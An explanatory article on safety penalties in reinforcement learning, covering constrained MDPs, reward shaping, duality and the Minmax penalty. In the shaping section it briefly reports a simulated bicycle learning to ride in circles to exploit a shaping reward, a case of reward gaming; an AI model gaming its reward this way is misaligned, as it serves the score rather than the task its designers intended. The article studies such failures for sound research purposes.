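# Safety penalties in reinforcement learning and their cost to task performance

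## What a safety penalty is and what it is meant to change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score rather than examples of correct behaviour. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. But a score for the task alone leaves out everything else the designer cares about. A warehouse robot that earns points only for fast deliveries has no reason to avoid a shortcut across a wet floor where it may skid. A common remedy is a safety penalty, a number the designer subtracts from the score whenever something unsafe happens, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The size of that number affects how much task performance the trained robot gives up for safety and, less obviously, how well it learns at all.

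### Agent, policy and return

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, which for the warehouse robot might be its position and its load, and chooses an action, such as moving forward or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. In current systems it is usually a neural network and usually outputs probabilities, so the agent sometimes takes an action other than the most probable one. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one delivery. The mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

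The agent's aim is a high return, which is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that it keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends and favours agents that reach their goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so one policy produces different returns in different episodes. The quantity to maximise is therefore the average return, called the expected return J_r(π).

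Many algorithms raise J_r(π) by following a policy gradient. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the normal return for that state. If the return was better than normal, the algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly to make that action more probable in that state, and if it was worse, less probable. Averaged over many episodes, these adjustments point along the gradient, which is the direction in which expected return rises most steeply. The method learns only from what the current policy tries and moves in small steps based on the local slope, a limitation that matters a good deal for safety penalties.

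### Cost and the penalised reward

To represent safety, the designer defines a second number alongside the reward, the cost c, which records unsafe events. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two typical forms. The cost can be an indicator, 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or it can vary continuously with the distance to the edge of the unsafe region. The expected cost J_c(π) is the total cost of an episode averaged over episodes, just as for reward.

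Authors differ on whether to discount the cost. The 2022 paper does, while *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a plain sum over an episode of fixed length. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts for about 37% of a collision at the start, so a discounted sum is a poor way to count collisions. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, the expected plain sum is the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

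The safety penalty merges the two numbers into one:

r′ = r − λc

The designer chooses the penalty weight λ. Because expectation is linear, an agent that trains on r′ is maximising J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) if reward and cost use the same discounting.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut over the wet floor, with a return of 10 and a cost of 1 per delivery, or a dry detour, with a return of 7 and no cost. Without a penalty, the shortcut is the best policy. With λ = 5, the shortcut is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour is still worth 7, so the detour becomes the best policy. The robot now takes the safe route, which lowers its task return by 3 points.

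This approach is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against fixed penalties but lists the reasons they are so popular across deep learning. A penalty produces one unconstrained objective that standard training code can handle directly, it assumes almost nothing about the problem's structure, and each training step takes about as much computation as before. Penalties may be even easier to use in reinforcement learning. *Position* requires the penalty term to be differentiable, but a policy gradient works from sampled numbers, so the designer can penalise any event that a sensor or simulator can flag. This may take only one changed line in the code that computes the reward, plus one number to choose.

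*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that in penalty-based methods, the penalty largely determines how the resulting policy behaves.

### The constrained problem

Safety requirements outside machine learning usually take the form of a limit: so many incidents per thousand hours and no more. The corresponding formal problem is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

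where d is the cost limit. A policy that respects the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. The technical name is a constrained Markov decision process. The 2022 paper credits the framework to Altman's work of 1998, and recent work such as *SGPC* (2026) still poses safe reinforcement learning in this form.

For the warehouse robot, d = 0.1 means at most one wet crossing per ten deliveries on average. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can stay within it and still produce an occasional episode with several unsafe events. Only d = 0 (with costs that are never negative) forbids unsafe events entirely.

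The limit d does not appear in r − λc. As Ramirez and colleagues put it, a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between the objective and the constraint, and the resulting level of safety is a by-product. The limit is measured in unsafe events per episode, which an inspector could count. The weight λ is measured in reward per unsafe event, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If someone multiplies all the robot's task rewards by ten and leaves λ at 5, the shortcut yields 100 − 5 = 95 and the detour yields 70, so the robot goes back to the wet floor.

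Ramirez and colleagues conclude from this that explicit limits allow more accountability than penalty weights, because one can check whether a trained robot meets "no more than one crossing in ten" but not whether it meets "λ = 5". Lowering λ to 4 relaxes the safety requirement while looking like routine tuning. Their argument covers only requirements that are not negotiable, and they accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better. This seems right. If the warehouse owner can honestly put a price on a skid (a broken crate, ten minutes of cleaning), then the true objective is task reward minus price times skids, and there is no limit for the penalty to miss. A penalty becomes a problem when nobody would accept a price, because λ is then used in place of a limit that was never written down.

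The word "penalty" also has an older meaning in optimisation. The classical penalty method, which *CSPO* (2026) sets out for constrained decision processes, penalises a policy only for its excess over the limit, J_c(π) − d. The reward r − λc has no such threshold, so the first unsafe event lowers the reward by λ even if a limit would have allowed it. Here, "safety penalty" means r − λc unless the context makes clear that the classical method is meant.

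### Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

Researchers often classify safety penalties as reward shaping, a loose term for any addition to the task reward. This label can mislead people into thinking that a penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The best-known theorem about reward shaping guarantees this only for additions of one special form.

Shaping in this narrower sense is meant to speed up learning. If the robot earns a reward only on delivery, it may wander for a very long time before it gets any information, so the designer adds hints along the way. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) explains that the agent trains on the task reward R plus a shaping term F, but the designer still judges it by R alone.

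Extra rewards meant to guide an agent can lead it away from the task if they are chosen carelessly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a line of four positions with a goal beyond the last. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle can gain 1 point per round trip indefinitely by going back and forth without reaching the goal. Something similar happened when Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

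Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of hint that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising the state is, and pays the agent the discounted change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line still give a bonus of 3 points for each move forward, but a move back now loses 3 points. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the hints.

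The general proof is a matter of cancellation. Over three steps, the shaping terms add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. In a task without end, the first term goes to zero when γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero because the usual convention sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

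Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of addition to the reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Other additions may still leave it unchanged in some environments, as Bahrpeyma notes.

A safety penalty is normally an addition of that other kind. It can't deter the agent unless the agent never gets it back, which rules out writing it as a potential. Suppose the wet-floor penalty were a potential Φ, equal to −λ on the wet floor and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The robot would lose λ when it drove onto the wet stretch and gain λ when it drove off, so the two would cancel and the shortcut would remain the best route.

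An unsafe event may also end the episode, for example when the robot tips over. If the tipped-over state had a negative potential, the agent would have no later step in which to recover the λ, so the added term would change the ranking of policies. The convention of setting the potential to zero at terminal states prevents this. That is useful when the term is meant only as a hint to guide learning, but it would remove the deterrent when the term is meant to discourage unsafe behavior.

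Shaping and safety penalties therefore have nearly opposite purposes. Shaping is still judged by R, so it has failed if the agent's final score on R drops. A designer adds a safety penalty because they think the policy that maximises R is the wrong one and want a different one. The penalty may leave the optimal policy unchanged, for instance if the dry route was already the faster one, but then it was hardly needed. A lower task return after training may result from the safer behaviour the designer asked for rather than from a fault.

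### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

It may also be a sign that training went wrong, which makes a penalty hard to judge. The penalty changes which policy scores highest on r − λc. It also changes how the agent learns, and so which policy the agent has when training stops. These two policies may not be the same.

Potential-based shaping can change how an agent learns without changing which policies are optimal. The invariance theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same, as Bahrpeyma stresses, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the speed of learning can vary with the choice of potential. A safety penalty usually changes both the course of learning and the optimal policies, and no theorem limits how much the optimal policies change.

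Raising λ from 5 to 15 in the robot example lowers the value of the shortcut to −5, while the detour is still worth 7 and staying in the loading bay all day is still worth 0. The detour remains the best policy, but training may go very differently. At λ = 5, either route is better than staying put, so the robot keeps driving and has time to learn that the detour is better. At λ = 15, an untrained robot that mostly drives straight across the wet floor loses points on the average trip. The policy gradient then makes setting out less probable, and the robot can end up with an over-cautious policy, one that avoids unsafe events by largely giving up the task.

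Once the robot hardly ever leaves the bay, it hardly ever samples the detour, so the gradient is computed from almost no data about that route. Performance reaches a plateau, staying nearly flat from one update to the next. This looks much like a finished training run, although a policy worth 7 points exists that training has not yet found.

A related obstacle is the saddle point, a setting of the policy's parameters where the expected penalised return has zero slope but rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground at the top of a mountain pass. A training method that follows only the gradient gets no direction there, even though nearby settings have a higher return.

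The robot in the bay can be in this position. Suppose that on its rare trips it would take five detours for every seven shortcuts, so that gains and losses cancel (5 × 7 against 7 × 5). Setting out slightly more often then doesn't change the average return, and neither does choosing the route more carefully as long as the robot stays at home. Doing both would raise the return, and setting out more often while choosing worse routes would lower it.

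## How the penalty weight decides which behaviour is best

Suppose for now that training never stalls and always finds the policy that scores highest on r − λc. That policy does not always change smoothly with λ, and for some cost limits no value of λ selects the best policy within the limit.

### Three routes and two thresholds

This example uses invented numbers. A delivery robot has three policies. Fast earns an average return of 10 and causes an average of 0.20 collisions per delivery. Careful earns 7 and causes 0.05 collisions. Idle stays in the loading bay, so it earns 0 and causes no collisions. With a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, a policy's penalised return is J_r − λJ_c, where J_r is its average return, J_c is its average number of collisions per delivery and λ is the penalty weight.

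| Weight λ | Fast (10 − 0.20λ) | Careful (7 − 0.05λ) | Idle | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | Fast |
| 10 | 8 | 6.5 | 0 | Fast |
| 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 | Fast and Careful tie |
| 100 | −10 | 2 | 0 | Careful |
| 140 | −18 | 0 | 0 | Careful and Idle tie |
| 200 | −30 | −3 | 0 | Idle |

Fast is the best policy for any λ below 20, Careful between 20 and 140, and Idle above 140. Each threshold is the number of points gained per extra collision by switching to the riskier policy. Switching from Careful to Fast adds 3 points and 0.15 collisions, or 20 points per extra collision, so Fast is better than Careful only when λ is below 20. Switching from Idle to Careful adds 7 points and 0.05 collisions, or 140 points per extra collision.

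Changing λ between thresholds has no effect on the robot's behaviour. Raising it from 25 to 135 makes the penalty for each collision more than five times as large, but the robot behaves the same. Raising it from 19 to 21, however, crosses a threshold and cuts average collisions from 0.20 to 0.05. Someone who tries a handful of values could reasonably conclude either that the weight hardly matters or that behaviour is extremely sensitive to it, which is part of why finding a weight is so laborious.

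There is one reassuring regularity. A larger weight never makes the best policy less safe. Let π₁ be the best policy at λ₁ and π₂ the best at a larger weight λ₂. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

J_r(π₁) − λ₁J_c(π₁) ≥ J_r(π₂) − λ₁J_c(π₂)

J_r(π₂) − λ₂J_c(π₂) ≥ J_r(π₁) − λ₂J_c(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂ cannot have the higher expected cost. The first line then implies that π₂ cannot have the higher return either. This result assumes that both policies are optimal, so policies from actual training runs may not satisfy it.

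### A limit that falls between two routes

Now let the warehouse owner set a cost limit of 0.10 collisions per delivery. Fast exceeds it. Careful stays within it, but with room to spare, and the robot can use that room by choosing at random before each delivery, taking Fast one third of the time and Careful two thirds of the time:

expected cost = ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅔ × 0.05 = 0.10

expected return = ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 7 = 8

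This mix solves the constrained problem, because a larger share of Fast would exceed the limit and a smaller share would lower the return. Mixing Fast with Idle instead would give a return of only 5.

No fixed weight makes this mixture the only best policy. At λ = 19.9 the best policy is to choose Fast every time, and at λ = 20.1 it is to choose Careful every time. At exactly 20, Fast and Careful both score 6, and so does every mixture of the two, including the one the owner wants (8 − 20 × 0.10 = 6). Training with that weight could therefore settle on zero or nine tenths instead of one third.

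The robot has to randomise because of the limit. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes the same action every time it is in the same state. A constraint removes that guarantee, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the robot needs only one extra action, which here is the second option at the point where it picks its route.

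Another odd effect of limiting averages is that the best behaviour in a location can depend on how often the agent starts there. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post by Szepesvári (2020), shows this with two locations. On the left, the agent can stay and get nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point on a separate safety score. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 point on both. Only the next step counts, and the average safety score must not fall below zero. If 80% of episodes start on the left, the agent can move right in at most a quarter of those. If at most half start there, it can move right every time. Without a constraint, one policy is optimal from every starting point. In the warehouse, collisions avoided on quiet days can offset risks on busy ones, whether or not the owner intended that.

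### The return-cost frontier and its convex hull

Suppose the owner dislikes having a robot toss a coin before each trip, so the engineers design a fourth policy, Middle, which is deterministic, earns 7.8 and causes 0.10 collisions. It is the best single policy within the limit. But Middle beats Careful only if λ is below 16 and beats Fast only if λ is above 22, so no value of λ makes it beat both. It comes closest at λ = 20, where it scores 5.8 and Careful and Fast each score 6.

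The reason is visible on a graph with expected cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, where each policy is a point. For a given λ, policies with the same penalised return lie on a straight line of slope λ, and the best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides upwards. The line can only make this last contact on the upper edge of the convex hull, the region enclosed by a string stretched tightly around the points. Idle, Careful and Fast are corners of that edge. Between Careful and Fast, the edge passes through a return of 8 at a cost of 0.10. Middle lies 0.2 below it, so no λ makes Middle the best policy.

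The same reasoning works for any policy below such a line. One mixture of the two end policies has the same expected cost as Middle but a higher return, so its penalised return is higher than Middle's for every λ. The mixture's penalised return is a weighted average of the two ends' penalised returns, so at least one end has a penalised return at least as high as the mixture's, and therefore higher than Middle's.

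The return-cost frontier is the set of policies whose return cannot be raised without raising cost. Middle is on the frontier if only deterministic policies are available, because no other deterministic policy earns more with as few collisions. If the robot may randomise, Middle is not on the frontier, because the mixture earns 8 at the same cost. Randomisation also removes any dents from the frontier. A fixed penalty weight can then make a corner policy the single best one, but a policy on a flat stretch between two corners can only tie with them for best. Without randomisation, the frontier can have dents, and no fixed weight makes a policy inside a dent the best.

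Ramirez and colleagues prove the same thing for ordinary optimisation with the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x is between 0 and π/2 and ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version, cos x + c sin x, is concave on that interval, so its minimum is always at an end. For c below 1 it is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which is safer than necessary and has the worst possible objective. With ε = 0.5, the constrained solution has an objective of about 0.87. Choosing between the two ends with a fair coin toss would give a better average objective of 0.5. A reinforcement learning policy can randomise in this way, but an engineer who ships a single fixed design can't.

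There may be good reasons to forbid an agent from choosing its actions at random. Szepesvári mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability, with autonomous driving as one of his examples. But forbidding random choices can greatly reduce the return, and it makes the problem much harder to solve. He retells a proof by Eugene Feinberg that treats a road map as a decision process in which each junction is a state, each road is an action, and the agent earns 1 point whenever it leaves its home junction. On a map with N junctions, the constraints require exactly the discounted return of an agent that comes home every N steps. A deterministic policy can only achieve this with a tour that visits every junction once, and there is no known fast method for deciding whether a map has such a tour. So even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints can be intractable.

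The robot example is an extreme case because it has so few policies. If the robot could drive at any speed, the frontier might be a smooth curve such as J_r = 100J_c − 250J_c², for costs up to 0.20. The penalised return then peaks at J_c = (100 − λ)/500. A weight of 50 gives exactly 0.10 collisions, with no tie, and every other limit on the curve has its own weight. Tasks with continuous actions may well be closer to this smooth case. But as Ramirez and colleagues point out, checking for dents requires knowing the frontier around the limit, and anyone who knows that has already solved the constrained problem.

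### When the two problems have the same value

Much of the theory about penalties and constraints concerns their optimal values. To compare them, subtract the penalty only for cost in excess of the limit and take the best score that any policy can reach:

D(λ) = max over π of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]

The term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the same as for r − λc. For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least the return of the constrained solution, because that solution stays within the limit d and the bracket therefore equals its return plus a bonus of zero or more. The lowest value of D(λ) is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the amount by which it exceeds the constrained solution's return.

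For the robot with d = 0.10, D(λ) is 10 − 0.1λ up to λ = 20 and 7 + 0.05λ from there to 140. Its lowest value is 8, at λ = 20, which equals the return of the one-third mixture, so the gap is zero. If the robot must be deterministic, its best return is Middle's 7.8. The lowest bound is still 8, so the gap is 0.2, which is the depth of the dent.

Altman (1998) used linear programming to prove that constrained decision processes with a countable set of states have no duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the same for continuous states and actions in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Idle satisfies this condition when the limit is 0.10. No policy can stay below a limit of zero, so their theorem doesn't cover a ban on collisions,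 although the gap happens to be zero there too in this small example.

Their proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected return is then the sum of the rewards weighted by these visit frequencies, and expected cost is a similar sum. Any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies is also the visit frequency of some policy. So if one policy is best for a cost limit of 0.05 and another for a limit of 0.20, each combination of return and cost on the straight line between them has a policy that achieves it. The best achievable return, plotted against the limit, therefore never falls below a straight line joining two of its points. A standard theorem of optimisation then implies that the gap is zero.

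In the robot example, the best return is 0 at a collision limit of 0, 7 at 0.05, 8 at 0.10 and 10 at 0.20. The return therefore rises by 140 points per collision up to a limit of 0.05 and by 20 after that, and these slopes equal the thresholds for λ. The slope at a given limit is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight which that limit determines. At exactly 0.05 the slope changes from 140 to 20, so a fixed penalty with any λ between those values produces the behaviour the owner wants.

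Real agents use neural networks, which can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that this matters little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy to within ε in every state, its visit frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the gap shrinks along with ε. With γ = 0.99, that bound is 100ε, so the network may need to match policies very closely. The bound covers only which policies the network can represent, and training may still fail to find the best of them.

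The result also depends on having one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers an agent that knows the transition probabilities only to within a range and must meet its constraint in the worst case. It gives a small example in which the gap is above zero but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This fits with the proof above, which needs return and cost to come from the same visit frequencies. Under uncertainty, the worst cases for return and cost may occur in different environments.

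### Why equal values can still give the wrong policy

Training with λ fixed at the multiplier can produce a policy that breaks the safety limit, even when the gap is zero and, as Paternain and colleagues say, weights and limits trace the same frontier. In the robot example, the constrained solution attains D(20) = 8 at λ = 20. Fast attains the same value, 10 − 20 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 8, with twice the permitted number of collisions.

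Several of the same researchers later made this point in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), which describes an agent that patrols three places. From the middle it must move to one of two outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return to the middle. Its task is to spend at least a third of the time at each outpost and otherwise as much time as possible in the middle. A simple solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which splits the time equally between the three places.

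If weights replace the requirements, a step in the middle earns 1 point and steps at the two outposts earn λ₁ and λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can in the middle, which is half the time. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays at that outpost forever. Each of these policies neglects at least one requirement, or can do so depending on which outposts it visits. The only remaining candidate is λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, where every step earns the same and all policies tie. The duality gap is zero and these multipliers are correct, but they don't determine which policy the agent should follow.

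Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution to the constrained problem maximises the penalised return at the correct multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. They expect such ties to be widespread, because a penalised problem is an ordinary decision process and so always has a deterministic best policy. If the constrained problem can only be solved by randomising, that deterministic policy ties with the randomised solution but does not solve the constrained problem. Fixing λ at the multiplier determines the policy only when there is a single best one, as on the smooth curve above.

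Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is sufficient "the scalarization fallacy" and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives her the same average winnings, so she could play rock every time. But Bob could then switch to paper and beat her. Her only safe strategy is one that Bob can't beat by changing his own. Similarly, the right policy is the one that would still be a good choice if someone adjusted λ in response to its collisions. Methods that adjust λ during training use this idea, but on problems like the patrol they tend to swing between the extreme policies rather than settle.

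### The dispute over a single reward

These results bear on a wider disagreement about whether one reward number can express every goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, defend the related claim that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. They also argue that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk. They regard formulations with several objectives as special cases, and they prefer to solve the general problem because its solution will also cover those cases.

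They also remark that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour. This is easy for Middle. At λ = 20, a bonus of 0.3 for taking its route raises its score to 6.1, making it the best policy. But the designer has to know beforehand that they want Middle, and training was meant to find that out.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a weighted sum cannot find solutions in the concave parts of the frontier. They add that some preferences have no scalar form, such as a strict ranking in which the robot compares policies by collisions first and uses deliveries only to break ties. In the three-route example, any λ above 140 reproduces that ranking. But a policy that earned 7 points with one collision in a million deliveries would need a weight above seven million to lose to Idle, and no finite weight is large enough for every case.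 They also reverse the argument about generality, since a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can also learn about all of them at once, so it can adapt quickly if the owner changes the limit.

Critics of scalar reward are right that a single fixed reward for each state and action does not in general pick out the solution of a constrained problem. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach that conclusion in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, despite the title, for a class of goals that includes constrained decision processes. Their claim covers only rewards that don't change over time. Szepesvári's claim is similarly limited, since he says that a constrained problem can't be recast as an ordinary one with the same states and actions. Defenders of scalar reward can therefore reply that the reward could change over time or the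 state could include more information. If the robot's state included a record of its past trips, it could take Fast on exactly every third delivery without flipping a coin, and a reward could penalise it for departing from that pattern.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues try to specify which goals satisfy the hypothesis rather than affirm or refute it. This seems more useful here, because a single reward can express a goal that penalises each collision according to how bad it is, but generally can't express one that sets a limit on collisions.

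### Averages and rare accidents

Like the cost limit, the fixed penalty accounts only for the average number of collisions. At λ = 100, each collision subtracts 100 points, ten times the return of the fastest delivery, and Careful is the best policy. It still collides in one run in twenty, assuming at most one collision per run. With twenty deliveries a day, that is about one collision a day, and only 36% of days have none. Training has worked as intended, because the expected penalty of 5 points per delivery is smaller than the 7 points that the delivery earns.

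In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) define safety more strictly, requiring the agent to stay inside a safe region for the whole episode with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The usual approach is to reward the agent for each step it spends in the safe region, but they find no straightforward relation between the size of that reward and the probability of staying safe for the whole episode. If the reward is large, the agent may, like Idle, be safe only because it never reaches its goal.

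A limit on the average gives some protection against accidents in a single run. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so if the expected number per episode is at most δ, the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Paternain and colleagues use this fact to turn their probabilistic requirement into an ordinary constraint. A limit of 0.10 guarantees that at least 90% of deliveries are free of collisions. It still allows ten collisions in one of every hundred deliveries, and the average penalty under r − λc is then the same as for one collision in every ten deliveries.

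The designer can prevent the pile-up by telling the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method of this kind by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds its allowance. This is meant to make the agent respect the limit with probability one, rather than on average. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, because its proofs about lost return and constraint violation require finite values. With the infinite penalty and an allowance of zero collisions, the robot would be left with Idle, because Careful occasionally hits something.

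## How large the penalty must be and what shape it can take

A finite penalty can be enough to make accidents as rare as possible. In the three-route example, any weight above 140 was enough. But finding that threshold required knowing every policy's return and collision rate, which a designer doesn't know before training. It would be more useful to have a way to calculate a sufficient penalty from general features of the task, such as the range of its rewards and the length of its episodes.

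### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive such a penalty in *ROSARL* for tasks in which every episode ends in one of several final states, some of them unsafe. They use no discounting and consider only policies that are certain to reach a final state, which excludes Idle. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability may still be high if the hazard is hard to avoid.

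Their method replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with a single negative number. According to their theorem, the optimal policy is safe whenever this number is below the Minmax penalty:

R̄_MIN = min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. The diameter D is the longest expected time to finish, over all states and policies. The controllability C measures how much the agent's choices alter the chance of a safe ending. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs.

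The formula comes from comparing a risky policy with a safer one. Episodes last at most D steps on average, so the risky policy can collect at most about (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D more reward before the episode ends. In some state, the safer policy lowers the chance of an unsafe ending by at least C, which reduces its expected penalty by at least C times the full penalty. If the full penalty is larger than (R_MAX − R_MIN) · D/C, this reduction is greater than any extra reward the risky policy could collect.

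If a robot can reach its dock by two equally safe routes, two different policies have the same chance of a safe ending. Taken literally, the definition of C then makes C zero, and the formula breaks down. The argument works with just the smallest difference above zero, and in their worked example Nangue Tasse and colleagues ignore choices that don't affect the chance of a safe ending.

### A chain of four states

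That example has a start s₀, an unsafe final state s₁, a halfway state s₂ and a goal s₃. Without randomness, action a₁ takes the agent from s₀ to s₂ and then to s₃, while a₂ takes it straight from s₀ to s₁. Each step earns −1. If entering s₁ also earns −1, the unsafe route returns −1 and the safe route returns −2, so the optimal policy goes to the unsafe state because that ends the episode sooner. Any reward below −2 for entering s₁ makes the safe route optimal. With D = 2, C = 1 and rewards ranging from −1 to 0, the formula also gives a Minmax penalty of −2.

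If each move can fail with probability p, a failed move at s₀ takes the agent where the other action would have led, and a failed move at s₂ leaves it where it is. The agent ends safely with probability 1 − p if it chooses a₁ and p if it chooses a₂, so C = 1 − 2p for p below one half. With p = 0.4, C is only 0.2 and the Minmax penalty grows to −10. Choosing the safer action lowers the chance of an unsafe ending from 60% to 40%, so each point of penalty changes the difference in value between the two actions by only 0.2 points. At p = 0.5, the two actions have identical effects, so no penalty can help.

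In this chain, however, −10 is far more than necessary. Both actions at s₀ can lead either straight to s₁ or the long way through s₂, but with different probabilities. Because the agent may have to wait at s₂, the long way is worth −1 − 1/(1 − p), or about −2.67 when p = 0.4. Action a₁ is more likely to lead the long way, so it is optimal once s₁ is worth less than −2.67. Randomness therefore makes the required penalty larger than −2, but by much less than the formula suggests.

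### A sufficient penalty, but not the smallest

This matters because the theorem's second part states that any penalty smaller than the Minmax penalty produces an unsafe optimal policy. The chain contradicts this, because with p = 0.4, a reward of −5 for entering s₁ is a smaller penalty than −10, and the optimal policy is still safe. The paper's own plots also contradict it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried a penalty based on 1/C without the diameter, and remark that it was enough when p was close to one half.

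The second part also fails in tasks where the nearest ending is the safe one. Suppose a robot stands one step from its dock, and on its other side a one-way ramp leads down to a stairwell in three steps. Each step earns −1, and rewards again range from −1 to 0. The formula gives −3, since D is 3 and C is 1. But the robot docks even if falling down the stairwell earns only −1, because docking returns −1 and falling returns −3.

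The Minmax penalty is best understood as a sufficient size, which in some tasks, such as the chain without randomness, is also the minimum needed. A smaller penalty may still produce a safe policy, but without the general guarantee. Keeping that guarantee by using the full Minmax penalty may lengthen training, since large penalties can slow learning.

### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Computing D and C requires the duration and ending probabilities of every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by using the agent's value function, its running estimate of the expected return from each state. The agent records the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far, V_MIN and V_MAX. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives min(R_MIN, V_MIN − V_MAX) in place of the normal reward. This formula treats C as 1, but in a noisy environment accidents lower the value estimates,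 which enlarges the penalty. Because the algorithm keeps the extremes, the penalty can only grow, and a badly wrong estimate early in training can enlarge it permanently.

The learned penalty was first tested on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal earned 1, each step earned −0.1, and a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. With fixed lava penalties between −5 and 0, small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones made training take longer to converge. The learned penalty gave a reasonable balance between failures and training time. It also grew when random actions were made more frequent, though failures still rose because the agent started next to the lava.

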